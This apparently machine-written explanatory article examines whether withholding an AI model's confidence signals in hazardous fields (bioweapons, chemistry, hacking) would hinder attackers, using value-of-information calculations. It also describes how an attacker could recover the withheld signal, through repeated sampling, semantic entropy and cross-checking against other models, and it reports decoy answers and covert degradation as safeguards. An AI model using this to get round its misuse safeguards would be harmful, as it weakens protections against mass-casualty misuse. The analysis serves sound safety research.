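# Does withholding an AI's confidence hinder attackers who can check its answers elsewhere?

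## Reliability signals, and what withholding them means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write equally fluent prose whether their answers are right or wrong. Many also hint at which answers to trust by giving a percentage, saying "probably", or stating that they cannot answer. These hints help most users, and researchers work to make them more accurate. In a few fields, chiefly biological weapons, chemical weapons and offensive hacking, the same hints could help someone who means harm. One proposed safeguard is to withhold the hints in those fields while still answering questions. How much this would hinder an attacker depends on how easily they can check the answers by other means.

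Suppose a hobbyist restoring an old sewing machine asks two AI assistants the same 100 questions, and each gets 85 right. The first sounds equally sure of every answer. The second marks 80 answers "99% sure", and 79 of those are right. It marks the other 20 "30% sure", and 6 of those are right. If the hobbyist checks those 20 against the manual, they will find 14 of the second assistant's 15 mistakes. To find as many of the first assistant's mistakes, they would have to check nearly all of its answers.

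The percentages are a *reliability signal*, meaning anything in a model's output that indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Such a signal can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example that predictions made at 90% confidence should be correct about 90% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the numbers used. If the first assistant wrote "85% sure" under every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find mistakes. If the second replaced its 99 and 30 with 70 and 60, its calibration would be poor, but the hobbyist would still know which 20 answers to check.

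Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first assistant scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 0.93. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that rescaling all of a model's confidence numbers together can repair calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same. A developer who wants to deny users the signal as a safeguard therefore has to destroy that order, since distorting the numbers while preserving their order removes little information.

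If the second assistant had declined to answer its 20 doubtful questions, that would have been *abstention*, which means declining because the model is unsure rather than because the request is dangerous. *Uplift* is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise use, here the manual and a web search. Two equally accurate assistants can give different uplift, and the size of the difference depends on the task. For a quiz on sewing machines, getting 85 answers out of 100 right is enough. But reassembling a mechanism that jams if one part goes in backwards is a *precision-dependent task*, meaning that it fails if any one of several specific details is wrong.

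### The forms a signal takes

*Confidence suppression* means deliberately withholding or flattening reliability signals in a hazardous domain while still giving answers. How this is done depends on the form of the signal.

A stated probability is the easiest signal to suppress, because the developer can train the model to leave the number out or to print the same number every time. How much the user loses depends on how good the number was. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the stated probabilities by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Their main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models nearly tied, both scoring 0.103 to three decimals. The stronger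 result is that five of the 15 did worse than a guesser who always writes 25%, several of them despite reasonable accuracy. Some models' stated probabilities would therefore mislead an attacker who relied on them.

A badly calibrated confidence number may still be useful. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on factual questions, and it got 27% right. Its stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by 53 percentage points on average, yet the AUROC was 0.81, so a user who ignored the inflated percentages and looked only at their order would have learned a good deal about which answers to doubt. Xi and colleagues also found a much better calibrated signal in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Users can read hidden states in an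 *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, but not through a service that returns only text.

Signals in the wording are harder to remove, because hedges such as "I think" or "typically" can appear anywhere in an explanation. Xi and colleagues count even the length of a model's written reasoning as a signal, one that users get without extra effort, though it isn't on a probability scale. Removing all these signals would mean rewriting the whole response in an even tone and hiding or rewriting the reasoning. Hedged wording is also a weak guide to whether an answer is right. In one example from Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York, rather than Glasgow, as the first British city to be European City of Culture. It said it was not entirely certain and gave its confidence as 85%.

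Abstention is a cruder signal, but a real one. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. Confidence measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times that of the rival explanations they tested. When they then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence, it abstained less; when they lowered it, it abstained more. An abstention therefore tells the user that confidence fell below some threshold, and an answer tells the user that it did not. To suppress this, the developer must make the model answer everything, guesses included. (Making it abstain on every question in the field would hide the signal as well, but that amounts to refusal.)

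A language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Some programming interfaces return these token probabilities. Suppression here means not returning them, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that commercial interfaces often restrict them already. Those restrictions are not evidence of a safeguard against misuse, and in models that reason before answering, suppression may withhold little useful information. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined three small Qwen3 models on two datasets and found that at least 94% of sampled answers had a final probability above 0.99, whether right or wrong. When the researchers swapped in reasoning for the opposite answer, the models nearly always switched answers, again with a probability close to 1. The final token gave the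 conclusion of the reasoning, but its probability reflected almost none of the uncertainty about that conclusion.

Users can also get evidence of reliability by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Changing a single response does not remove this evidence.

### Neighbouring safeguards, and whether anyone suppresses confidence

Suppression withholds the model's confidence but still gives the user its best attempt at an answer. A refusal gives the user nothing, and the user knows it. Removing knowledge from the model, by filtering training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards, makes the answers themselves worse. A *decoy answer* is deliberately wrong and made to look right. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers refusal, knowledge removal and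 decoys. It also lists "tar pitting", in which the system detects harmful use and then quietly slows down or degrades its responses. The Forum marks both tar pitting and decoys as experimental. None of the taxonomy's capability, behavioural or monitoring measures withholds only the confidence and leaves the answer intact.

As far as the public record shows, no developer has said that it suppresses confidence in hazardous domains, so the measure is still a proposal. The nearest published version is in an appendix to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, which suggests using calibrated uncertainty only inside the system, to route or escalate risky cases, and not showing it to users. The reason given is that attackers could use confidence scores to find the inputs on which a model's defences are weakest; the appendix does not discuss hazardous knowledge.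 It also says that hiding the scores would not fully remove the problem.

The closest a large developer has come to this was in June 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against its use in building rival AI systems, rather than against misuse in biology, chemistry or cyber. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) reproduced the original wording, which described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company said that users would not see the degradation, and researchers objected at once, above all to the secrecy. Within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, as Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have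 ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Lowering the quality of answers is closer to tar pitting than to suppression, but the episode does show that a developer was willing to try a covert measure.

Anthropic says it tells users when it intervenes on requests in the hazardous fields themselves. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, describes classifiers that detect requests touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model then answers and the user sees a notice of the switch. The programming interface blocks the request by default and gives a reason.

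An unannounced measure would leave no such record, and an outsider could easily mistake ordinary miscalibration for suppression. The same card reports that chemists testing Mythos 5 complained that it presented derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. They were using a version with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic lists the trait among the model's weaknesses, so flat confidence in a hazardous domain can arise without anyone intending it.

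### The argument for suppression

Those complaints are also the best starting point for arguing that withholding confidence hinders attackers. Expert testers, asked how much a model would help an attacker, counted the lack of a usable reliability signal as a limit on that help. In Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, experts had likewise criticised speculative predictions stated as confidently as established steps.

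The reason is that errors compound over a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has 18 steps, each resting on one answer, and each answer is right with probability 0.85, independently of the rest. All 18 are right with probability 0.85<sup>18</sup>, or about 5%. The number 18 comes from a trial for the Mythos Preview card, in which Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a full protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Anthropic graded the protocols on 18 points, and an error on any one of them would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 participants who had the model averaged 4.3 such errors, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

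Suppose someone has an 18-step protocol with four fatal errors. If a signal marks the doubtful steps, they have a handful of problems to work on. Without one, the errors could be in any of 3,060 combinations of steps, and a failed attempt at the whole procedure does not reveal which combination is the right one. On this view, knowing which answers to doubt is itself a capability, and a developer can withhold it without making the model less accurate.

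In the economics paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), calibration lets users delegate only the tasks a model does well, without changing the model's competence. The value of a perfect reliability signal equals the expected loss from being unable to screen out the bad tasks, and it shrinks as the model becomes more reliable. This applies imperfectly to misuse, because the paper's user gains by dropping a bad task, while someone following a procedure can't drop a step. A warning helps that person only if they have another way to get the step right.

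### The objection

An attacker who can't see an AI's confidence can still check its answers by asking the model again, searching the literature, asking a different model or running a test. But the attacker can no longer check only the answers that a confidence signal would have marked as doubtful, so finding out whether answers are right takes more time and money and carries more risk of exposure. If each check is quick, cheap and safe, the attacker can simply check everything. Withholding confidence hinders the attacker when checks are slow, expensive or conspicuous.

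*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the situation in the objection. People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group had only the internet. The other could also use several leading models and compare their answers, which the researchers allowed because a real attacker could do the same. The group with the models was 4.16 times as accurate. But the study did not measure how much of the gain came from comparing models, and the models on their own often beat the people using them, so people evidently did not always make good use of the extra opinions. A second model is also a poor check where *correlated errors* are common, meaning that different models, or repeated answers from one model, tend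 to be wrong in the same way.

The argument also assumes that undetected errors are what stop attackers, which may be wrong. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect score in its virology trial would leave a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out. Much of that gap is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. If attackers fail because they lack that skill, it matters less whether they could tell good instructions from bad.

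### Who is checking

The objection is stronger for some attackers than for others. A novice, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, can compare texts or models with one another, but has little basis for judging whether an answer is plausible and usually cannot test it. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, CB-1, is based on whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who are not far above novice level.

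A trained individual can check more of a model's answers. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 could tell sourced quantities from invented ones by deriving them again. In a small trial (seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet), Anthropic still found significant uplift, even though the model expressed the same confidence throughout. People are less able to check answers outside their own field. Several experts testing Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that this impression might partly come from failing to notice its errors there.

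A reliability signal mostly saves time for a funded group, which can divide the checking among specialists and run its own tests. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts whom such a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The people who most need a warning are often the least able to act on it. A novice who learns that a step is doubtful may be unable to fix it, and a funded group would probably find the error without help. Withholding the AI's confidence is most likely to hinder a trained person working alone and partly outside their field, who could fix the step but may well not notice that it is wrong.

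## What a reliability signal is worth when answers can be checked

Anyone who gets an answer from an AI model can act on it straight away or check it first. The *verification cost* is the money, time and risk of exposure involved in finding out whether the answer is right. Acting on a wrong answer also causes losses, such as wasted materials or a lost month. A short calculation shows the value of knowing which answers to check.

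### The value of a signal for one answer

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *q*, acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and always replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Without a signal, the user has no reason to treat one answer differently from another. Checking every answer costs *c* each. Checking none costs *qL* each on average. The user picks the cheaper policy, so the expected cost per answer is

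min(*c*, *qL*).

Now suppose the model marks a share *h* of its answers as confident and the rest as doubtful. Confident answers are wrong with probability *q*<sub>h</sub>, and doubtful ones with a higher probability *q*<sub>l</sub>. The signal doesn't change how many answers are wrong, so the two rates must average out to the old one: *q* = *h*·*q*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − *h*)·*q*<sub>l</sub>. But the user can now choose a policy for each group separately, and the expected cost per answer becomes

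*h*·min(*c*, *q*<sub>h</sub>*L*) + (1 − *h*)·min(*c*, *q*<sub>l</sub>*L*).

The value of the signal is the difference between these two costs. It depends on how expensive a check is:

- If *c* is below *q*<sub>h</sub>*L*, even confident answers are worth checking. The user checks everything with or without the signal, which is therefore worth nothing.
- If *c* is between *q*<sub>h</sub>*L* and *qL*, a user without the signal checks everything, while a user with it skips the confident answers. The signal is worth *h*(*c* − *q*<sub>h</sub>*L*).
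- If *c* is between *qL* and *q*<sub>l</sub>*L*, a user without the signal checks nothing, while a user with it checks the doubtful answers. The signal is worth (1 − *h*)(*q*<sub>l</sub>*L* − *c*).
- If *c* is above *q*<sub>l</sub>*L*, no answer is worth checking, and the signal is again worth nothing.

The signal's value peaks at *c* = *qL*, where it equals *h*(*q* − *q*<sub>h</sub>)*L*. At that point, a user without the signal does equally well by checking every answer or none. Around the peak, the signal makes *selective checking* worthwhile, where the user checks only the answers it marks as doubtful.

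Withholding the signal has different effects on the two sides of the peak. When checking takes a lot of effort, the attacker stops checking and misses errors that the signal would have exposed. When checking takes fairly little effort, the attacker checks everything. This takes more work, but it also catches the few errors among the confident answers, so the attacker ends up with *fewer* mistakes than someone who trusted the signal. Withholding the signal therefore makes attackers more likely to fail, and not just work harder, only when checking takes a lot of effort or they can't do enough of it.

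### Numbers from a biosecurity test

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports figures that fit this calculation. In September 2026, the researchers tested JEV, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option it is given instead of writing text. The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could assist misuse. JEV correctly answered 85.2% of the 1,273 four-option biology questions (WMDP-Bio). On the 60% of questions where it was most confident, it got 97.1% right.

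So *h* = 0.6, *q* = 0.148 and *q*<sub>h</sub> = 0.029, which makes *q*<sub>l</sub> about 0.33. If *L* is 100, the costs per answer are as follows.

| Cost of a check | Without the signal | With the signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (checks everything) | 1.0 (checks everything) | 0 |
| 10 | 10.0 (checks everything) | 5.7 (checks the doubtful) | 4.3 |
| 14.8 | 14.8 (either policy) | 7.7 (checks the doubtful) | 7.1 |
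| 20 | 14.8 (checks nothing) | 9.7 (checks the doubtful) | 5.1 |
| 40 | 14.8 (checks nothing) | 14.8 (checks nothing) | 0 |

At best, the signal cuts the user's expected cost by nearly half. It helps only when a check costs between about 3% and 33% of the loss from acting on an error.

This illustration doesn't measure misuse. The costs are invented, and nobody in the audit tried to use the answers. The perfect check is also an assumption, because Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares set the doubtful questions aside without correcting them. They stress that a high score on WMDP isn't evidence of a capability, since its creators wrote it to measure how well developers can remove hazardous knowledge from models.

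The same audit covers chemistry and cybersecurity. It also includes ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions from LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills. The last two columns of the table below follow from the published accuracies.

| Test | Wrong overall | Wrong among the confident 60% | Wrong among the doubtful 40% | Peak value (*L* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 14.8% | 2.9% | 33% | 7.1 |
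| WMDP chemistry | 27.0% | 10.2% | 52% | 10.1 |
| WMDP cyber | 36.6% | 21.1% | 60% | 9.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 46.3% | 40.0% | 56% | 3.8 |

JEV separated right from wrong answers best in biology, but the peak values are higher for chemistry and cyber because there were more errors to find. On ProtocolQA, its confidence hardly helped. That result is based on few questions, but it is a reason not to assume a signal that works on factual questions will work as well on practical ones.

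### Ten answers that must all be right

Suppose a precision-dependent task needs ten independent answers, each as reliable as JEV's biology answers. If the user checks none of them, all ten are correct with probability 0.852<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.20. If the user can check only four and has no signal, they have to pick the four at random, and the six unchecked answers are all correct with probability 0.852<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.38. With a signal, they can check the doubtful answers, of which there are four on average, and the six confident ones are all correct with probability 0.971<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.84.

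Without the signal, a user would need nine checks to do as well, so withholding it adds five checks. A user who can run all ten doesn't need the signal.

Selective checking helps much less if the confident answers aren't very reliable. With JEV's error rates on the cyber questions, the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.24. Even after checking every doubtful answer, the user would fail about three times in four, because one confident answer in five is wrong.

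*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking on real tasks, using a quick, noisy score for each answer and a full check that took more resources but settled whether the answer was right. In Sudoku, where a single wrong digit often makes the rest of the puzzle unsolvable, fully checking every step solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 full checks per puzzle. Using full checks mainly where the score left doubt solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, or 46% fewer. Relying on the score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive, selective checking made a smaller reduction, from 2.8 full checks per problem to 2, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

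These results support the idea that knowing which answers to check can save a good deal of checking. They don't show that this knowledge has to come from the model's stated confidence. Kiyani and colleagues list agreement between repeated answers, critiques by other models and simple software tools as possible sources of the quick score, and a user may have access to some of these no matter what the developer withholds.

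### Finding the fault after a failed test

A reliability signal can also help the user locate an error after a failure, a use the calculation so far leaves out. If the user skips the checks, tries the whole procedure and sees it fail, they know that something is wrong but not where.

Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, worked out the best order for inspecting the parts of a device, such as a printer, when exactly one part is faulty. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that part *i* is faulty and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the cost of inspecting it, inspecting the parts in descending order of *p*<sub>i</sub>/*c*<sub>i</sub> minimizes the expected cost. The order doesn't affect the expected cost of repairs.

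Suppose one of ten steps is wrong, and each takes the same effort to check. Without a signal, the user finds the error after 5.5 checks on average. Now suppose the model marks four steps as doubtful, with the error rates from the biology test. Given that exactly one step is wrong, each step's chance of being that step is proportional to its odds of being wrong, *q*/(1 − *q*). These odds are about 0.48 for a doubtful step and 0.03 for a confident one, so the error is among the four doubtful steps with probability 0.92. A user who checks those steps first finds the error after 2.5 checks on average if it is among them and 7.5 if it is not, or about 2.9 overall.

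If some checks take more effort than others, the signal still largely determines the order in which to do them. A step marked doubtful is about 16 times as likely to be the source of the error as one marked confident, so the user should check it first unless that takes more than 16 times as much effort.

Assuming a single fault makes sense for a printer that worked yesterday, because two parts seldom break at once, but much less sense for a procedure that has never worked. With ten answers at the biology test's error rate, only about 44% of failed procedures would contain exactly one error. In the rest, the user corrects a step, repeats the whole procedure and sees it fail again. They can still use a signal to decide where to look next, but the repeated trials may use far more resources than the checks.

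### When the assumptions fail

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches and corrects only a share *d* of them, it is worth making only if it costs less than *dqL*, and all the earlier formulas hold with *dL* in place of *L*. If checks catch half the errors, the peak value of the signal in the biology example falls from 7.1 to 3.6. In the example with ten answers, checking the four doubtful ones gives a success rate of 0.41 instead of 0.84, compared with 0.28 for four random checks. Poor checks therefore hurt attackers with or without a signal, and they reduce the value of the signal the developer could withhold.

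A check can also reject a right answer. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) considers several checks with different costs and error rates, plus an infallible one at the highest cost, and counts both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances as errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives bounds for a person who questions a model about a claim they can't verify as a whole. Adding fallible checks lowers the bounds on accepting both false and true claims, so a review can be too long as well as too short. If each check wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, ten right answers all pass only 35% of the time. A reliability signal therefore has some value even when checks are free, because it can be used to avoid putting right answers through an error-prone check.

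The ten-answer example also treats errors as independent. If errors cluster, the task is easier than the example suggests. In the extreme case, where the answers are either all right or all wrong, the user succeeds 85% of the time without checking, and a single check shows which case they are in, so a signal adds little. A check that shares the model's mistakes, as a second AI model often does, lowers *d*. This does the most harm when the second model fails on the same questions that the first marked as doubtful, because those are the only answers that selective checking covers.

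The loss from an error also varies from step to step. If a check costs 20, the biology signal is worth about 5 on a step where an error costs 100. It is worth nothing when an error costs 50, because even a doubtful answer isn't worth checking, or when an error costs 1,000, because even a confident answer is worth checking. An attacker who knows which steps are critical can check those without any signal.

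Losses may also depend on one another. In weather forecasting, *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports that a forecast's value is highly sensitive to assumptions about how losses compound. Losses also depend on one another in the ten-answer task, because correcting one answer achieves nothing if another is still wrong. Suppose that success is worth 100 and failure nothing. Without a signal, each further check raises the chance of success by more than the one before, so the best plan is to check all ten answers if a check costs less than about 8, and none if it costs more. With a signal, the best plan is to check only the doubtful answers if a check costs between about 3 and 16. If a check costs between 8 and 16, withholding the signal would therefore lead an attacker who follows the best plan to check nothing and succeed 20% of the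 time instead of 84%. This is the most favourable case for confidence suppression. If a check costs between 3 and 8, the same attacker would check all ten answers and always succeed, but would spend more on checking than with the signal.

A check may also show that an answer is wrong without supplying the right one. If the user can't repair any of the errors, checking leaves their chance of success in the ten-answer task at 0.20. They can then use the signal only to decide which attempts to abandon. That would save money and reduce the risk of exposure, but it wouldn't make any single attempt more likely to work.

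Finally, the user has to know roughly how often confident and doubtful answers are wrong. With JEV, they could easily misjudge this. Its "confidence" field is a rescaled probability, so an even split between two of four options appears as 0.33. Answers to which JEV gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong 3.9% of the time in biology and 7.5% of the time in cyber. On a set of questions about the scientific literature, 8 of 21 such answers were wrong. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. An honest researcher can test a threshold on questions with known answers, but an attacker working on an unfamiliar problem may have no such questions.

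### The theory of the value of information

Meteorologists have used nearly the same calculation since the early twentieth century. In Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a user can pay *C* to protect against bad weather or risk a loss *L*. Without a forecast, the user's best option is to always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper, just as an AI user without a reliability signal checks every answer or none. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) still uses this formula as the baseline for judging forecasts of extreme rain.

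A forecast is worth most to users whose ratio *C*/*L*, the cost of protecting against bad weather divided by the loss this prevents, equals the frequency of that weather. In one rain forecast that Richardson examined, users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. He cites estimated ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Similar estimates for attackers, with *C* as the cost of checking an answer, would show whether their ratios fall in the range where a reliability signal is useful.

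Richardson also shows how to use a forecast that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Each user should protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds their own *C*/*L*. Similarly, a user with well-calibrated confidence figures should check an answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds *c*/*L*. The 60/40 split in the biology example is only one possible cut, so JEV's full set of probabilities, if properly calibrated, would be worth at least as much as the split and could be useful over a wider range of costs.

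Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, generalized this reasoning in the 1960s. The value of information is what a decision-maker would pay for it before choosing. It is zero if no possible message would change the choice, and it can't exceed the value of perfect information. With a perfect signal, the user would check only the wrong answers, at an average cost of *qc*. At the peak in the biology example, that would save 12.6 per answer. JEV's confidence saves 7.1, about 57% of that.

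The mathematician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment, or source of information, more informative than a second if every level of risk (expected loss) that a user can achieve with the second is also achievable with the first, whatever the decision. He proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first. Flattening a model's confidence amounts to adding noise in this sense, so it can't lower the expected loss of an attacker who uses information well, but it may leave that loss unchanged.

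*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as an answer being right or wrong, signals can be compared using two kinds of error. For a reliability signal, these are failing to flag a wrong answer and flagging a right one. One signal is better for every user only if, at every rate of one error, its rate of the other is no higher. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, averages over those rates, so a signal with a higher AUROC can still be less useful to an attacker for whom one kind of error matters more.

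### Why more accurate models make the signal less valuable

The two kinds of error also show what happens as models improve. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the signal marks as doubtful, and *F* the share of right answers that it marks as doubtful. In the biology example *H* is about 0.88 and *F* about 0.32. The peak value can then be written as

(*H* − *F*)·*q*(1 − *q*)·*L*.

If the signal separates right from wrong answers as well as before, *H* − *F* stays the same, and the signal's value is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). When errors are uncommon, halving the error rate nearly halves that value.

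Results for a more accurate model fit this pattern. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3% over 1,218 test prompts, and 2.6% among the 80% of answers in which the model was most confident. With *L* at 100, the peak value is 3.8, about half that for JEV's biology answers. If a task needed ten such answers, two would be doubtful on average. The user would succeed 47% of the time without checking, 54% after checking two answers at random and 81% after checking the doubtful ones. The signal therefore adds 27 percentage points over random checks, compared with 46 in the biology example. The task and the split differ, so this isn't a clean test of the formula.

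If *H* and *F* stayed at the biology values and the error rate fell to 1%, the peak value would be about 0.6, and no check costing more than about 3% of the loss would be worth making. Ten unchecked answers would all be right 90% of the time, so suppression would make little difference. A hundred unchecked answers would all be right only 37% of the time, but checking the 32 or so that the signal marked as doubtful would raise that to 89%. Better models therefore weaken the case for suppression in short tasks first, while in long tasks a signal can still determine whether an attacker with a limited number of checks succeeds.

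## Estimating reliability by asking the same model again

Even if a developer withholds a model's confidence, a user can estimate it by asking the same question several times. Language models choose each word partly at random, so ten runs may produce answers that agree or answers that conflict. The user can treat agreement as a sign of confidence, without needing outside knowledge, a laboratory or access to the model's internals.

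### From voting to semantic entropy

To get better answers from a model, Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency* in work published in 2023. The method runs the model several times on the same problem and keeps the most common answer. Suppose each run is right 60% of the time and all the wrong runs give the same alternative. A vote among nine runs is then right 73% of the time. But if each run is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong.

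Also in 2023, Manakul and colleagues used the same variation to find invented statements. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, generates a passage, then several more from the same prompt, and checks whether the extra passages support each sentence of the original. Facts a model has learned well tend to recur, while invented details tend to change. For short answers, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines a simpler measure, the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning.

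The best-known version is *semantic entropy*, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

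Suppose the hobbyist with the old sewing machine asks an assistant ten times which bobbin it takes. Seven answers, in different wordings, name class 15, two name class 66 and one names class 221. The largest group's share is 0.7, and the entropy is 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the three minority answers had named three different bobbins, the largest share would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94, because it also reflects how scattered the other answers are. In both cases, the hobbyist has a reason to look up the bobbin, although the assistant never expressed doubt.

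Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one on the life sciences. Its average AUROC was 0.790 with ten samples per question. Entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact word sequences scored 0.691, because differences in phrasing raised it even when the meaning was the same. The models dated from 2023 and were much weaker than current ones.

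The calculation in the bobbin example uses only counts of answers, so it can be done even when the model's confidence is withheld. Farquhar and colleagues had to work from GPT-4's text alone, because at the time it returned neither token probabilities nor hidden states. They took 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 again. Disagreement among the new answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

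However, long texts need many more queries. With three new answers per question, even one question for each of the 150 claims would take 450 answers. Grouping the answers also takes judgement. In one example, some answers gave the exact date of a television service's launch and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although all the answers were compatible.

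### Agreement in newer models

Sampling recovers only part of what a good stated confidence would provide. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares agreement between samples with stated confidence in three models that reason before answering, on 17 tasks. With few samples, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence does. Combining the two works best, and with two samples it raises AUROC by up to 12 points (on a 100-point scale) on average. Users can't combine them if the model's confidence is withheld.

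*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a user loses by sampling repeatedly instead of seeing the model's stated confidence. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for a Claude Sonnet model, while agreement with three extra samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. Since 0.5 is chance, a user who sampled instead would keep a little under two-thirds of the discrimination above chance. These figures are imprecise because the two models made only nine and eight errors in the audited sample. Agreement with three extra samples is also a crude measure, since it can take only four values and most answers end up tied.

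On difficult science questions, agreement can be a poor guide to correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer for all 12 pairings of models and tests, but never one above 0.6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

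That result is more relevant to misuse than the trivia scores, because an attacker would presumably ask about technical matters that few people know. But it doesn't show that withholding the model's stated confidence would hinder the attacker much, since that confidence may also be unreliable on questions this hard.

Access to a model's internals helps surprisingly little with choosing among its answers. Xi and colleagues had a hidden-state signal that was much better calibrated than stated confidence, but using it to pick the best of several sampled answers to each question worked only about as well as majority voting. The hidden states mainly showed which questions the model could answer, and were much worse at showing which of its answers to a given question was right.

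### Errors that repeat

Suppose the hobbyist next asks when the sewing machine first went on sale, and all ten answers are 1951, so the entropy is zero. If the hobby websites in the model's training data had all copied the same misprint, the date would be wrong, and the hobbyist couldn't tell from the ten answers.

If a model makes an error in a share *s* of its runs, the chance that *n* further runs all repeat it is *s*<sup>n</sup>. An error that appears in half of all runs has a 12.5% chance of recurring in all of the next three runs and a 0.1% chance of recurring in all of the next ten. For an error that appears in 95% of runs, the chances are 86% and 60%. Extra runs therefore soon expose arbitrary errors but do little to expose errors the model makes nearly every time.

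Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They acknowledge that it can't detect a misconception the model learned from its training data. In the trivia comparison above, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of the Sonnet model's eight.

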